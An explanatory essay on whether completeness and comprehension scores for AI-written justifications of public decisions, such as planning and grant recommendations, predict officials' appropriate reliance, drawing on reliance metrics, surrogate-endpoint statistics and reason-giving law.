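# Explanation completeness and stakeholder comprehension as measures of trust in AI recommendations for public decisions

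## AI recommendations in public decisions and why their justifications are scored

Public bodies decide many individual cases, such as who gets a grant, whose house extension may go ahead, and who has to repay a benefit. In some agencies, an AI system now reads the case first and recommends an outcome. The official, the public employee who decides the case, may accept or reject this recommendation. Systems built on large language models (programs that generate text) can also write a justification, which gives reasons for the recommendation. Those reasons may or may not describe how the system arrived at it.

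A justification can be scored on completeness and comprehension. Completeness is the share of required items on a stated list that the text contains, such as the reasons, the sources of the facts and the regulations applied. Comprehension is what a reader can correctly state, infer or predict after reading the text, which is different from finding it clear. Developers and agencies can obtain both scores before they use a system on real cases, then offer the scores as evidence that people may trust its recommendations. The strength of that evidence depends on whether high scores are associated with people following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

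### From the case file to the appeal

A case starts as a file containing the application form, the supporting documents and anything else the agency already holds. The AI system takes facts from the file, applies the rules available to it and returns a recommendation with a justification. The official reads both, compares them with the file as far as time allows, and decides. The affected person, whose claim, permit or duty the decision settles, then gets a letter that may reuse much of the justification. If that person objects, someone else reviews the case.

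In June 2026 three English councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, were testing a prototype for householder planning applications, such as those for a loft conversion or an extra bedroom. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*, the prototype sorts applications, summarises the key information and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. A qualified officer must review and approve every assessment before the council decides. A Barnet executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* says the tool can also draft the foundations of a report. An officer who works from that draft edits the system's reasons as well as reading them, and the council may adopt some of the system's wording.

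*Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), published on Google DeepMind's site, describes PlanAssist, a tool the company developed with the UK government for routine planning checks. It reports that PlanAssist cuts assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. This is the company's own figure for speed, and it does not measure how often officers caught a wrong assessment. GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) reports an expansion to 12 more councils.

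Officials can make the final decision only if the system is designed to let them. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, give an example of a contract clause that would require the system to let an official override any recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Without both entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the official followed the recommendation.

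The form of a justification depends on which body makes the decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an experiment with draft rulings in the style of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Each draft upheld, dismissed or partly upheld an allegation. Its justification typically named the legal basis, showed how the facts met or failed the statutory conditions, discussed both parties' positions and reached a reasoned conclusion. The experimenters limited the text to provisions and facts they had already extracted, because language models tended to cite provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist.

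### Who reads the justification

The official is the first to read the justification, and needs it to check whether the recommendation is right without redoing the whole case, which would use up the time the system was meant to save. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an agency can have oversight mechanisms that are unusable in practice because the interface is poor or the official has too little time.

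People affected by a decision need the justification so that they can understand the decision and, if necessary, contest it. Administrative law imposes a duty to give reasons for this purpose, according to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025). Decision letters can fail at this even when no AI is involved. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), people dealing with SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, struggled to decipher the letters' bureaucratic language. The benefit calculation was so opaque that applicants could not verify it or understand their appeal rights, including the right to challenge an amount the agency had approved.

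People who have been refused something also want to know what would change the answer, and correct reasons do not always tell them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of denied requests in 420 episodes from seven rule systems. Language models that judged whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. Where a denial had several independent grounds, they did not distinguish explanations that would have helped the person from those that would not. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Some of the rule systems admit or reject requests to computer services, which is very different from applying welfare law, but refusals with several independent grounds are fairly common in benefits offices too.

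Reasons are also of little use to someone who does not know where to send an objection. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, therefore lists a "rationale explanation" separately from a "responsibility explanation". The first gives the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language, and the second covers whom to contact for a human review.

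On appeal, a third reader of the text must decide whether the first decision stands. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, which used the French family-benefit agency's fraud-detection algorithm as a case for discussion. It distinguishes judicial from non-judicial ways of contesting a decision, so the third reader may be a judge or another official. In English planning appeals, that reader now has some help tracing where a text came from. The Planning Inspectorate updated its guidance on 23 September 2026, and *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) explains that parties must state what they used AI for and in which passages, what checks they made, and that they take responsibility for accuracy. A planning authority that uses AI to summarise consultation responses must still supply the originals.

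Besides the parties, the stakeholders include auditors, investigators and the public. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, list the five groups that the transparency standard IEEE P7001 recognises: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. They also cite interviews in which people moved between such roles, so the groups are less distinct in practice than in the standard. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy will not be enough to make the public accept decisions of this kind, because people also want reasons they can follow and a credible review. Abiri draws this from research on how people respond to authorities in general, and it is not yet known how far it applies to machine-written text.

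### An invented case: the home-adaptation grant

Take an invented case. A city gives grants for home adaptations, such as a ramp or a level-access shower, and its AI system recommends refusing one. The justification makes three statements:

- The household's income is €31,000 a year, with a reference to the tax statement in the file.
- That figure is the assessed income under Article 5 of the grant regulation, which lays down how to assess income.
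- Article 4 sets the limit for a grant at €28,000.

The recommendation to refuse is wrong because the applicant qualifies for a hardship exception in Article 9 of the same regulation. The justification does not mention Article 9, but each of its statements is true, clearly written and correctly cited, and the refusal seems to follow from them.

An official who checks the three statements against the file and the regulation will find that all three are correct. To catch the error, the official has to already know about Article 9 or look for it. The applicant is less likely to catch it, because a letter based on this text explains why the income is too high but doesn't mention that the limit might not apply. An appeal body would probably read the whole regulation, but only if the applicant appeals.

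The omission is plausible. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that checking legal support takes more than asking whether a cited text entails a statement, because rules interact with definitions, exceptions, burdens of proof and the facts of the case. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions under explicit rules and for their justifications, includes a similar example, in which a contract problem had three conditions, on returning or destroying material, copying it and retaining it. The model assessed each condition correctly but based its decision only on the third. Its answer was right, but the benchmark's checking program marked the justification as incomplete. Unlike the conditions neglected in that example, which did not affect the outcome, the provision neglected in the grant case reverses it.

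### How scores enter a purchase

An agency that buys a recommendation system would like to know in advance whether its officials will use it well. To test this directly, the agency needs officials to decide cases whose correct outcome it already knows, with the recommendation in view. It then has to count how often they accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Scoring the system's justifications takes less work, and the agency can use the same test for several suppliers.

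Agencies can require such tests when they buy AI systems. Abbasi and colleagues describe how to turn an ethical principle into a requirement on how people and the system interact, and then into a clause in the tender. Transparency, for instance, becomes a requirement that the system explain its recommendations in a user-friendly way. The clause makes this mandatory and requires scenario-based tests before the agency accepts delivery. Agencies can also use the usability of explanations to help rank competing bids. In each case, the agency has to specify what the system must explain, to whom, and at what stage. The scheme is conceptual, and the paper leaves its validation to future work. It shows where agencies could use a completeness or comprehension score in procurement, but not what the score would predict about officials' later decisions.

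### The argument from scores to trust

Behind the use of such scores lies an assumption that much of the research on explanation shares. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) identifies it as the belief that explanation precedes trust and enables it, so that people trust what they understand. (The paper itself calls the assumption intuitively appealing and possibly incomplete.) For public decisions, one can spell out the argument in three premises:

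1. A more complete justification gives readers what they need to check the recommendation.
2. Readers who understand the justification can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.
3. Readers who can tell them apart act accordingly.

High scores for completeness and comprehension indicate appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow only the right recommendations because they can tell them from the wrong ones.

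The first premise is about the text. An official cannot test a reason the system does not give or look up a regulation it does not name, and must find each missing item unaided. In the grant case, a reference to Article 9 would have pointed the official to the decisive provision.

The second premise is about the reader's judgement. Suppose a different justification had compared the household's gross income with the limit, without first making certain deductions that Article 5 requires. A reader who understood that the limit applies to assessed income could see the mistake, but one who had only skimmed the figures could not.

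The third premise, which moves the argument from judgement to conduct, is that the official who sees the mistake writes a different decision and the applicant who sees it appeals. The conclusion needs all three premises. Experiments can provide evidence on each, because each is a claim about how people behave or what they can do with a text.

### A framework that lists both scores

*Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) proposes AI agents that would recommend sites or allocate resources, check each proposal against zoning and other rules, and give planners a recommendation with an explicit chain of reasoning. Planners would then accept or revise it. The table of metrics at the end of the paper includes "explanation completeness", the percentage of decisions with complete justifications that cite sources and regulations, and "stakeholder comprehension",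 a rating from 1 to 5 of how well non-experts can understand the system's rationales.

The completeness metric is the share of recommendations that come with a complete justification, so 150 out of 200 gives a score of 75%. A justification that lacks one regulation counts the same as one that gives no reasons at all. The paper does not define "complete", and the result in the grant case depends on the definition. The refusal passes if a justification only has to contain reasons, sources and regulations, but fails if it must cite every provision that governs the case. The comprehension metric is about as loosely defined, since the table does not specify who gives the rating or whether readers have to answer questions about what they read.

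The framework also has a composite, the decision quality score, which is a weighted sum of three terms:

DQS = ω₁ · CSR + ω₂ · Q + ω₃ · VAS, with ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ = 1

CSR is the share of hard constraints, such as zoning rules, that the proposal satisfies. Q is a weighted sum of the coherence, completeness and traceability of the reasoning chain, though completeness is again not defined. VAS measures how well the proposal serves planning objectives such as equity and sustainability. The score does not include comprehension, so a system could reach the top score with justifications that no resident can follow.

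Another metric in the same table, "decision agreement", comes closer to measuring behaviour. It is the rate at which planners' decisions match the system's recommendations. But agreement would rise if an official accepted the wrongful refusal of the grant, just as it would if the official accepted a correct one.

All of this is a proposal from a position paper that Yang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They did not test whether any of the metrics predicts good decisions. They list the correctness and completeness of reasoning chains as an open problem, because language models can produce reasoning that is plausible but invalid.

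Related schemes do not combine the completeness and comprehension scores in this way. Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet records which kinds of question a system can answer ("why?", "why not?", "what if?") and how reliable its explanations are, but assigns no numbers. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) benchmarks models against the judgement of professional planners, so it tests the models' planning rather than residents' understanding. The completeness measure comes mostly from work on legal reasons and citation checking, and the comprehension measure mostly from studies of readers.

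## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Assessing the value of completeness and comprehension scores requires comparing them with an outcome that distinguishes following right recommendations from following wrong ones, which Yang and colleagues' "decision agreement" does not do. Research on AI advice offers several candidates, often under overlapping names. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar whose participants reviewed an existing taxonomy of criteria for evaluating explanations. They found trust and reliance either missing from it or inadequately defined.

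### Attitude and act

Trust is an attitude. In a common definition, from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, people trust an agent when they expect it to help them achieve their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI."

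Reliance is an act: the person follows the recommendation. An agency with suitable logs can observe it directly.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Suppose that two officials receive the wrongful recommendation to refuse the home-adaptation grant. One trusts the system but rejects the recommendation because she remembers the hardship exception in Article 9. Her colleague thinks the system is poor but accepts the recommendation because he has forty files waiting. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point with a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available.

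The second official also over-relied, because he accepted a wrong recommendation. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct recommendation. If he overrode a correct refusal the next day because he still thinks the system is poor, he would have made both errors in two days, and neither could be detected from his overall acceptance rate.

Appropriate reliance takes more than the absence of these errors. Under the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), people must be able to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on that distinction. An official who accepts everything during a week in which the system makes no mistakes will decide every case correctly, but nobody learns whether she would have noticed a mistake. Another official may notice a mistake but still over-rely on the system, signing anyway because overriding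 it means writing a report to his manager.

Some errors are impossible for an official to detect. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to identify, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to accept every recommendation if the system is more accurate than the official and none if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if the official can detect at least some errors, such as the omission of Article 9.

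### Three ways of counting

Raees and Papangelis reviewed how experiments measure people's reliance on AI. They searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 of the 729 results. These were peer-reviewed studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and researchers used their behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. They excluded several studies that reported accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind but didn't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

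The 22 studies follow three different views. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice: accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, and which also considers what the person had decided before seeing the advice. The remaining two take the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, with the label each view gives them:

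| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
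| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

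The same behavior sometimes has different labels under the three views. When someone abandons a wrong decision to follow correct advice, this is a beneficial form of "over-reliance" under the dominance view but a success under the other two.

The appropriateness view leaves out the four combinations in which the advice merely confirms the first decision. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because an official who decided to refuse, saw a recommendation to refuse and then refused may have relied on the system, on herself or on both, and her behaviour does not show which. For the other four combinations they define two ratios:

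Relative AI reliance = (cases in which a person who was first wrong switched to right advice) ÷ (all cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which a person who was first right kept to that decision against wrong advice) ÷ (all cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and someone who scores 1 on both discriminates perfectly. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of scores the appropriateness of reliance. They regard a perfect pair as a theoretical goal, but count reliance as appropriate if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

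Calculating the ratios requires knowing what the person would have decided without help. Experimenters therefore ask participants to decide, show them the advice and let them revise, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review did this in at least one experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions nobody decides independently before the AI's advice arrives, and that a person's first decision may also anchor the second. An agency whose officials see the recommendation as soon as they open the file can work out how often they accept right and wrong recommendations, once it knows which were right, but it needs a separate test to calculate either ratio.

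### One hundred recommendations

In a hypothetical example, officials decide 100 cases with a system that is right in 80 of them. At first they see only its recommendations. Later they decide 100 comparable cases in which each recommendation comes with a justification.

| | Recommendation only | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
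| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 5 (25%) |
| Good outcomes (of 100) | 64 | 69 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 10 points | 5 points |

With justifications, good outcomes rose from 64 to 69, even though the officials became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They now accept 79 recommendations instead of 68, including more right ones and more wrong ones. Because most recommendations are right, accepting more of them increases the number of good outcomes, and the agency could truthfully announce that justifications improved decisions.

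A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues separates the two effects. Let p be the system's accuracy and A the share of recommendations that officials accept. If the officials cannot tell right from wrong at all, their expected accuracy is

A · p + (1 − A) · (1 − p)

With p at 0.80, officials who accept 68% of recommendations at random would get 60.8% of cases right, and officials who accept 79% at random would get 67.4%. The officials in the example beat the random figure by 3.2 points without justifications and by only 1.6 points with them. The extra acceptance therefore added 6.6 points and the loss of discrimination subtracted 1.6, which gives the 5-point improvement that the agency sees.

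Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of the quality of reliance. It scores the officials' accuracy from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst result possible for the number of recommendations they accept and 1 is the best. In the example, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Part of that fall would occur even if officials accepted recommendations at random, since their score would drop from 0.32 to 0.21. But the officials' lead over random acceptance still halves, from 0.08 to 0.04.

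The total also depends on how often the system is right, which the officials do not control. If they behaved as before but the system were right in only 60 of 100 cases, perhaps because the regulation had just changed, they would reach 58 good outcomes with or without justifications. At any lower accuracy, justifications would reduce the total. The gap would stay at 10 points without justifications and 5 with them.

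Reporting only the gap would also be a mistake. Officials who accepted 10% of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones would have a gap of 10 points too, but would decide only 28 of the 100 cases correctly. An evaluation should therefore report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations. Anyone who knows the system's accuracy can then calculate the total and the gap.

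With both rates, the agency can also give different weights to the two kinds of error, which count equally in the total. In the example, justifications prevent eight rejections of right recommendations but cause three more acceptances of wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the justifications make things worse. A difference that large is plausible when the wrong recommendation is to refuse a ramp that the applicant needs to leave the house.

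*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with real participants. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

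To calculate the two ratios for the invented case, suppose that the officials first decided alone and got 62 cases right in each batch: 50 of the 80 in which the system was right, and 12 of the 20 in which it was wrong. Suppose also that they never abandoned a decision that the system confirmed. Of the 56 right recommendations that they accepted without justifications, 50 confirmed their own decision and 6 corrected a mistake. Relative AI reliance therefore rises from 6 out of 30 (20%) without justifications to 14 out of 30 (47%) with them. Relative self-reliance falls from 8 out of 12 (67%) to 5 out of 12 (42%). The officials fall short of Schemmer and colleagues' standard both times, because the system alone would have got 80 cases right.

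A published over-reliance rate means little until one knows how the researchers calculated it, because the same behaviour gives very different figures depending on the denominator. Without justifications, officials accept 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%. If one counts only wrong recommendations on cases the officials had first judged correctly, they accept 4 of 12, or 33%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides those 4 cases by all 42 in which the official and the system first disagreed, which gives 10%. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to overall behaviour, and call people over-reliant when they accept a larger share of recommendations than the system gets right. By that definition, officials who accept 79% of recommendations from a system that is 80% accurate would be slightly under-reliant, even though they accept 15 of its 20 wrong recommendations.

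Wrong recommendations are also scarce in a test of this size, so a fall from 8 correct rejections to 5 could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases to include more errors. Their model, which classified hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, was right 86% of the time, but it had misclassified half of the 16 reviews that each participant saw. This gives better estimates of how people respond to mistakes. However, the total accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to accuracy in actual use, so an agency would have to recalculate it with its own system's error rate.

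### What trust scores and interventions tell

Raees and Papangelis argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Their main reason is that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong. An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Adding explanations raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7, so the trust questionnaires alone would not have shown the effect.

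In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the AI were more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. But following advice is appropriate only when the advice is right, and the correlation does not show whether participants followed the right advice. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported less reliance on the system, while those who made more use of its explanations reported more. An official's lower questionnaire score could therefore result from careful checking.

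The review's claim is best read as a warning about what questionnaires measure. Raees and Papangelis counted and classified studies but did not pool the correlations between trust and appropriate reliance. Those correlations may be well above zero in some settings, for example where people have used a system long enough to learn which cases it gets wrong. Most of the studies look at one-off interactions, which give participants little chance to learn this.

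Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. The review classifies the influence on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent in six. The positive group includes second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the advice. Explanations that point to similar examples or highlight influential features mostly had no effect. The negative group is harder to interpret because it includes task difficulty and a poor first impression of the system, neither of which is an attempt to improve reliance.

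A count of this kind also misses cases in which one ratio improves while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who received example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who received only feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people who received no explanation. Whether this effect is positive depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

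### What a score could predict

The claim that a comprehension score "predicts appropriate reliance" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Officials who understand a justification better are probably also somewhat better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, if only because an official with twenty years of experience in grants will do well on both. Since experience could explain the correlation, it is weak evidence that a clearer justification improves officials' judgment. Rewriting the justification so that a newcomer scores as high on comprehension as the veteran does not give the newcomer the veteran's knowledge of Article 9. The correlation could still help an agency decide whom to train or how to assign cases.

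The claim may also be that, across cases within one system, officials respond more appropriately to recommendations with complete justifications than to those with gaps. Case difficulty confounds this comparison. In a simple case with two provisions, the system cites both in full and the official can check them in a minute, while a case with five interacting exceptions is harder for both the system and the official. If the correlation holds, the agency can use low completeness scores to select files for a second look, but it still would not know whether adding the missing citations would help the officials.

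A buyer comparing two suppliers needs to know whether officials will rely more appropriately on the system whose justifications score higher. A developer who revises a template to raise its score faces the same question. To answer it, researchers have to assign people at random to different designs and measure both the score and the reliance under each. The argument from scores to trust depends on this comparison between designs, because a score can justify choosing one design over another only if changing the design changes how appropriately officials rely on the system.

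### Why a correlation is not enough

Medical researchers face the same problem. A drug trial would ideally count strokes or deaths, but these can take years to accumulate, so researchers may measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call blood pressure a surrogate endpoint, and strokes or deaths the true endpoint. Here, the score would be the surrogate endpoint and appropriate reliance would be the true endpoint.

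Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a criterion that he himself described as rather restrictive. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, gives the formal conditions, which Prentice wrote for the rate at which patients reach an endpoint over time. For a single outcome they can be simplified. Let Z be the design of the justification, S the score, and T the outcome, here whether the official relied appropriately:

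- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). Knowing the score helps to predict the outcome.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once the score is known, knowing which design produced it does not improve the prediction.

Any effect of the design on the score must also change the average outcome. A correlation establishes only the condition in the first line. The condition in the second line is much harder to meet, because the design must affect reliance only through what the score measures.

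Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a surrogate measure can correlate perfectly with the true outcome within each group of a trial and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the treatment. In an invented example, officials read either a short justification or a longer, more polished one, then take a ten-point comprehension test. Their discrimination is the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. In both groups, each extra point of comprehension goes with exactly 5 more points of gap, but at any given score the gap is 15 points smaller with the longer version. Officials who read the short version score 6 on average and have an average gap of 30 points. Those who read the longer version score 8 on average, so their average gap is 5 × 8 − 15 = 25 points. The longer version raises comprehension but worsens discrimination,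 even though the two correlate perfectly within each group.

The 15 points could come from an effect that the comprehension test does not measure. One possible effect, mentioned by Schemmer and colleagues, is that people sometimes take an explanation as a general sign of competence and then over-rely. An official may understand every sentence of a refusal and, because it is polished, not open the regulation. Completeness scores have the same weakness, since added citations give the official more to check but may also make checking seem unnecessary.

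Several later authors think Prentice asked for too much. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. It also describes an alternative, principal stratification, which requires, among other things, that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Comprehension would fail this requirement if, for example, a warning to check for exceptions led officials to open the regulation but did not improve their answers about the justification.

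Another approach does not require a perfect surrogate. Researchers collect many randomised comparisons and examine how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome. For justifications, each comparison would test two designs and report the differences in comprehension score, acceptance of right recommendations and acceptance of wrong ones. If larger gains in comprehension regularly went with more acceptance of right recommendations and no more acceptance of wrong ones, an agency could reasonably use the score to choose between designs, even if some of a design's effect on acceptance did not come through comprehension.

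An agency choosing between two suppliers has only one such comparison, and usually only the scores from it. It would have to take the rest of the evidence from earlier experiments, which is safe only if their readers and cases resembled the agency's own. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay participants, and about half of the 22 acknowledged as a limitation either this or the use of tasks outside the participants' expertise.

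## What makes a justification complete

A completeness score depends on who drew up the list of required items, and Yang and colleagues did not specify a list. "Completeness" also has other meanings, for instance in research that divides a model's output among its inputs, where it can mean that the shares add up to the whole. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, point out that explanations have no ground truth. An assessor therefore has to decide which properties a good justification should have, rather than compare it with a single correct version.

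For public decisions, the list of what a justification must include can come from the law, from readers' questions or from the process that produced the recommendation. A justification that is complete by one of these standards can omit much of what another requires.

### What the law requires

English law has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but the courts impose one where fairness requires it. The leading case is *ex parte Doody* (House of Lords, 1993). Judges recommended the minimum time that people serving mandatory life sentences for murder should spend in prison, and the Home Secretary then set it. The Lords held that he must tell prisoners what the judges had recommended and why, and must explain any departure from the recommendation. Without reasons, a prisoner could not know whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct.

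*Doody* is mainly about when decision-makers must give reasons. A later planning case, *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), is more helpful on what those reasons must contain. The Lords held that reasons can be short and need not cover every relevant consideration, but they must be intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main issues in dispute. What the reasons must cover therefore depends on what the parties argued about.

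French law is closer to a checklist. Its code on relations between the public and the administration requires a reasoned decision to state the considerations of law and fact on which it rests. If an agency used an algorithm to reach a decision about someone, that person can also ask for four things:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
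- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation
- the operations it carried out

An assessor can check these one by one. The last two suit a formula that adds up points much better than they suit a language model, because none of a language model's billions of parameters stands for a factor such as income.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a more detailed explanation is not always better. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither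 is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A score that only counts the items present cannot reflect this ruling, because excess detail never lowers it.

The right in C-203/22 applies to decisions made solely by automated means, which seems to exclude a recommendation that an official may reject. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated calculating a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a system's recommendations if officials nearly always follow them.

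Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* avoids this difficulty because it covers any decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the agency to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III. That annex includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public assistance, so it probably covers the home-adaptation grant, but it does not list building permits.

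It is less clear when this right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so by its wording the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has the right yet. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists the system. The European Commission has published only draft guidelines on classification, in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

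Systems already in use may have even longer to comply. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. As worded, this grace period could also delay the right to an explanation. For now, an applicant has a stronger legal basis for requesting one under data protection law or national rules on giving reasons.

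Guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator, has the longest list, although it does not bind agencies as a statute would. It covers six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, the data used, the steps taken to treat people fairly, the system's safety and performance, and its likely impact on individuals and society. The ICO expects organisations to decide which types matter most in their setting, so agencies still have a say in what counts as complete.

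Some of these items justify the decision, and others describe how the agency reached it. A justification can fully state the facts and the law without revealing that an AI system was involved, or describe the system at length without giving the reason for the refusal. If an agency combines both kinds of item into a single percentage, the result does not show which kind is missing.

### Developers who were given a list

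Developers may not produce everything on a list, even when they have it in front of them. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this with 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had worked in the field or done an internship or research in it. In a task that took about eight hours, each student wrote a general description of an AI device and an explanation of an individual diagnosis. The device examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness.

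In the first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy and assessed their own compliance. Half of the versions were a single sentence and half added a detailed list. The stated purpose also varied: effective collaboration between people and AI, the dignity of individuals, or none. Neither length nor purpose made much difference. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their version required it, but they rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, which every version required. They also often claimed to have met requirements that they had obviously missed, which is a reason to distrust completeness scores that suppliers give themselves.

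In the second experiment, all 70 participants, who took the course the following semester, received the detailed list and were graded on whether they complied with it. They also knew that the general description was for nurses or volunteers and the individual explanation was for patients. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked, but only 20% of participants reported which personal data the device had used, and only 47% provided a way to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged users to report problems but didn't say whom to contact.

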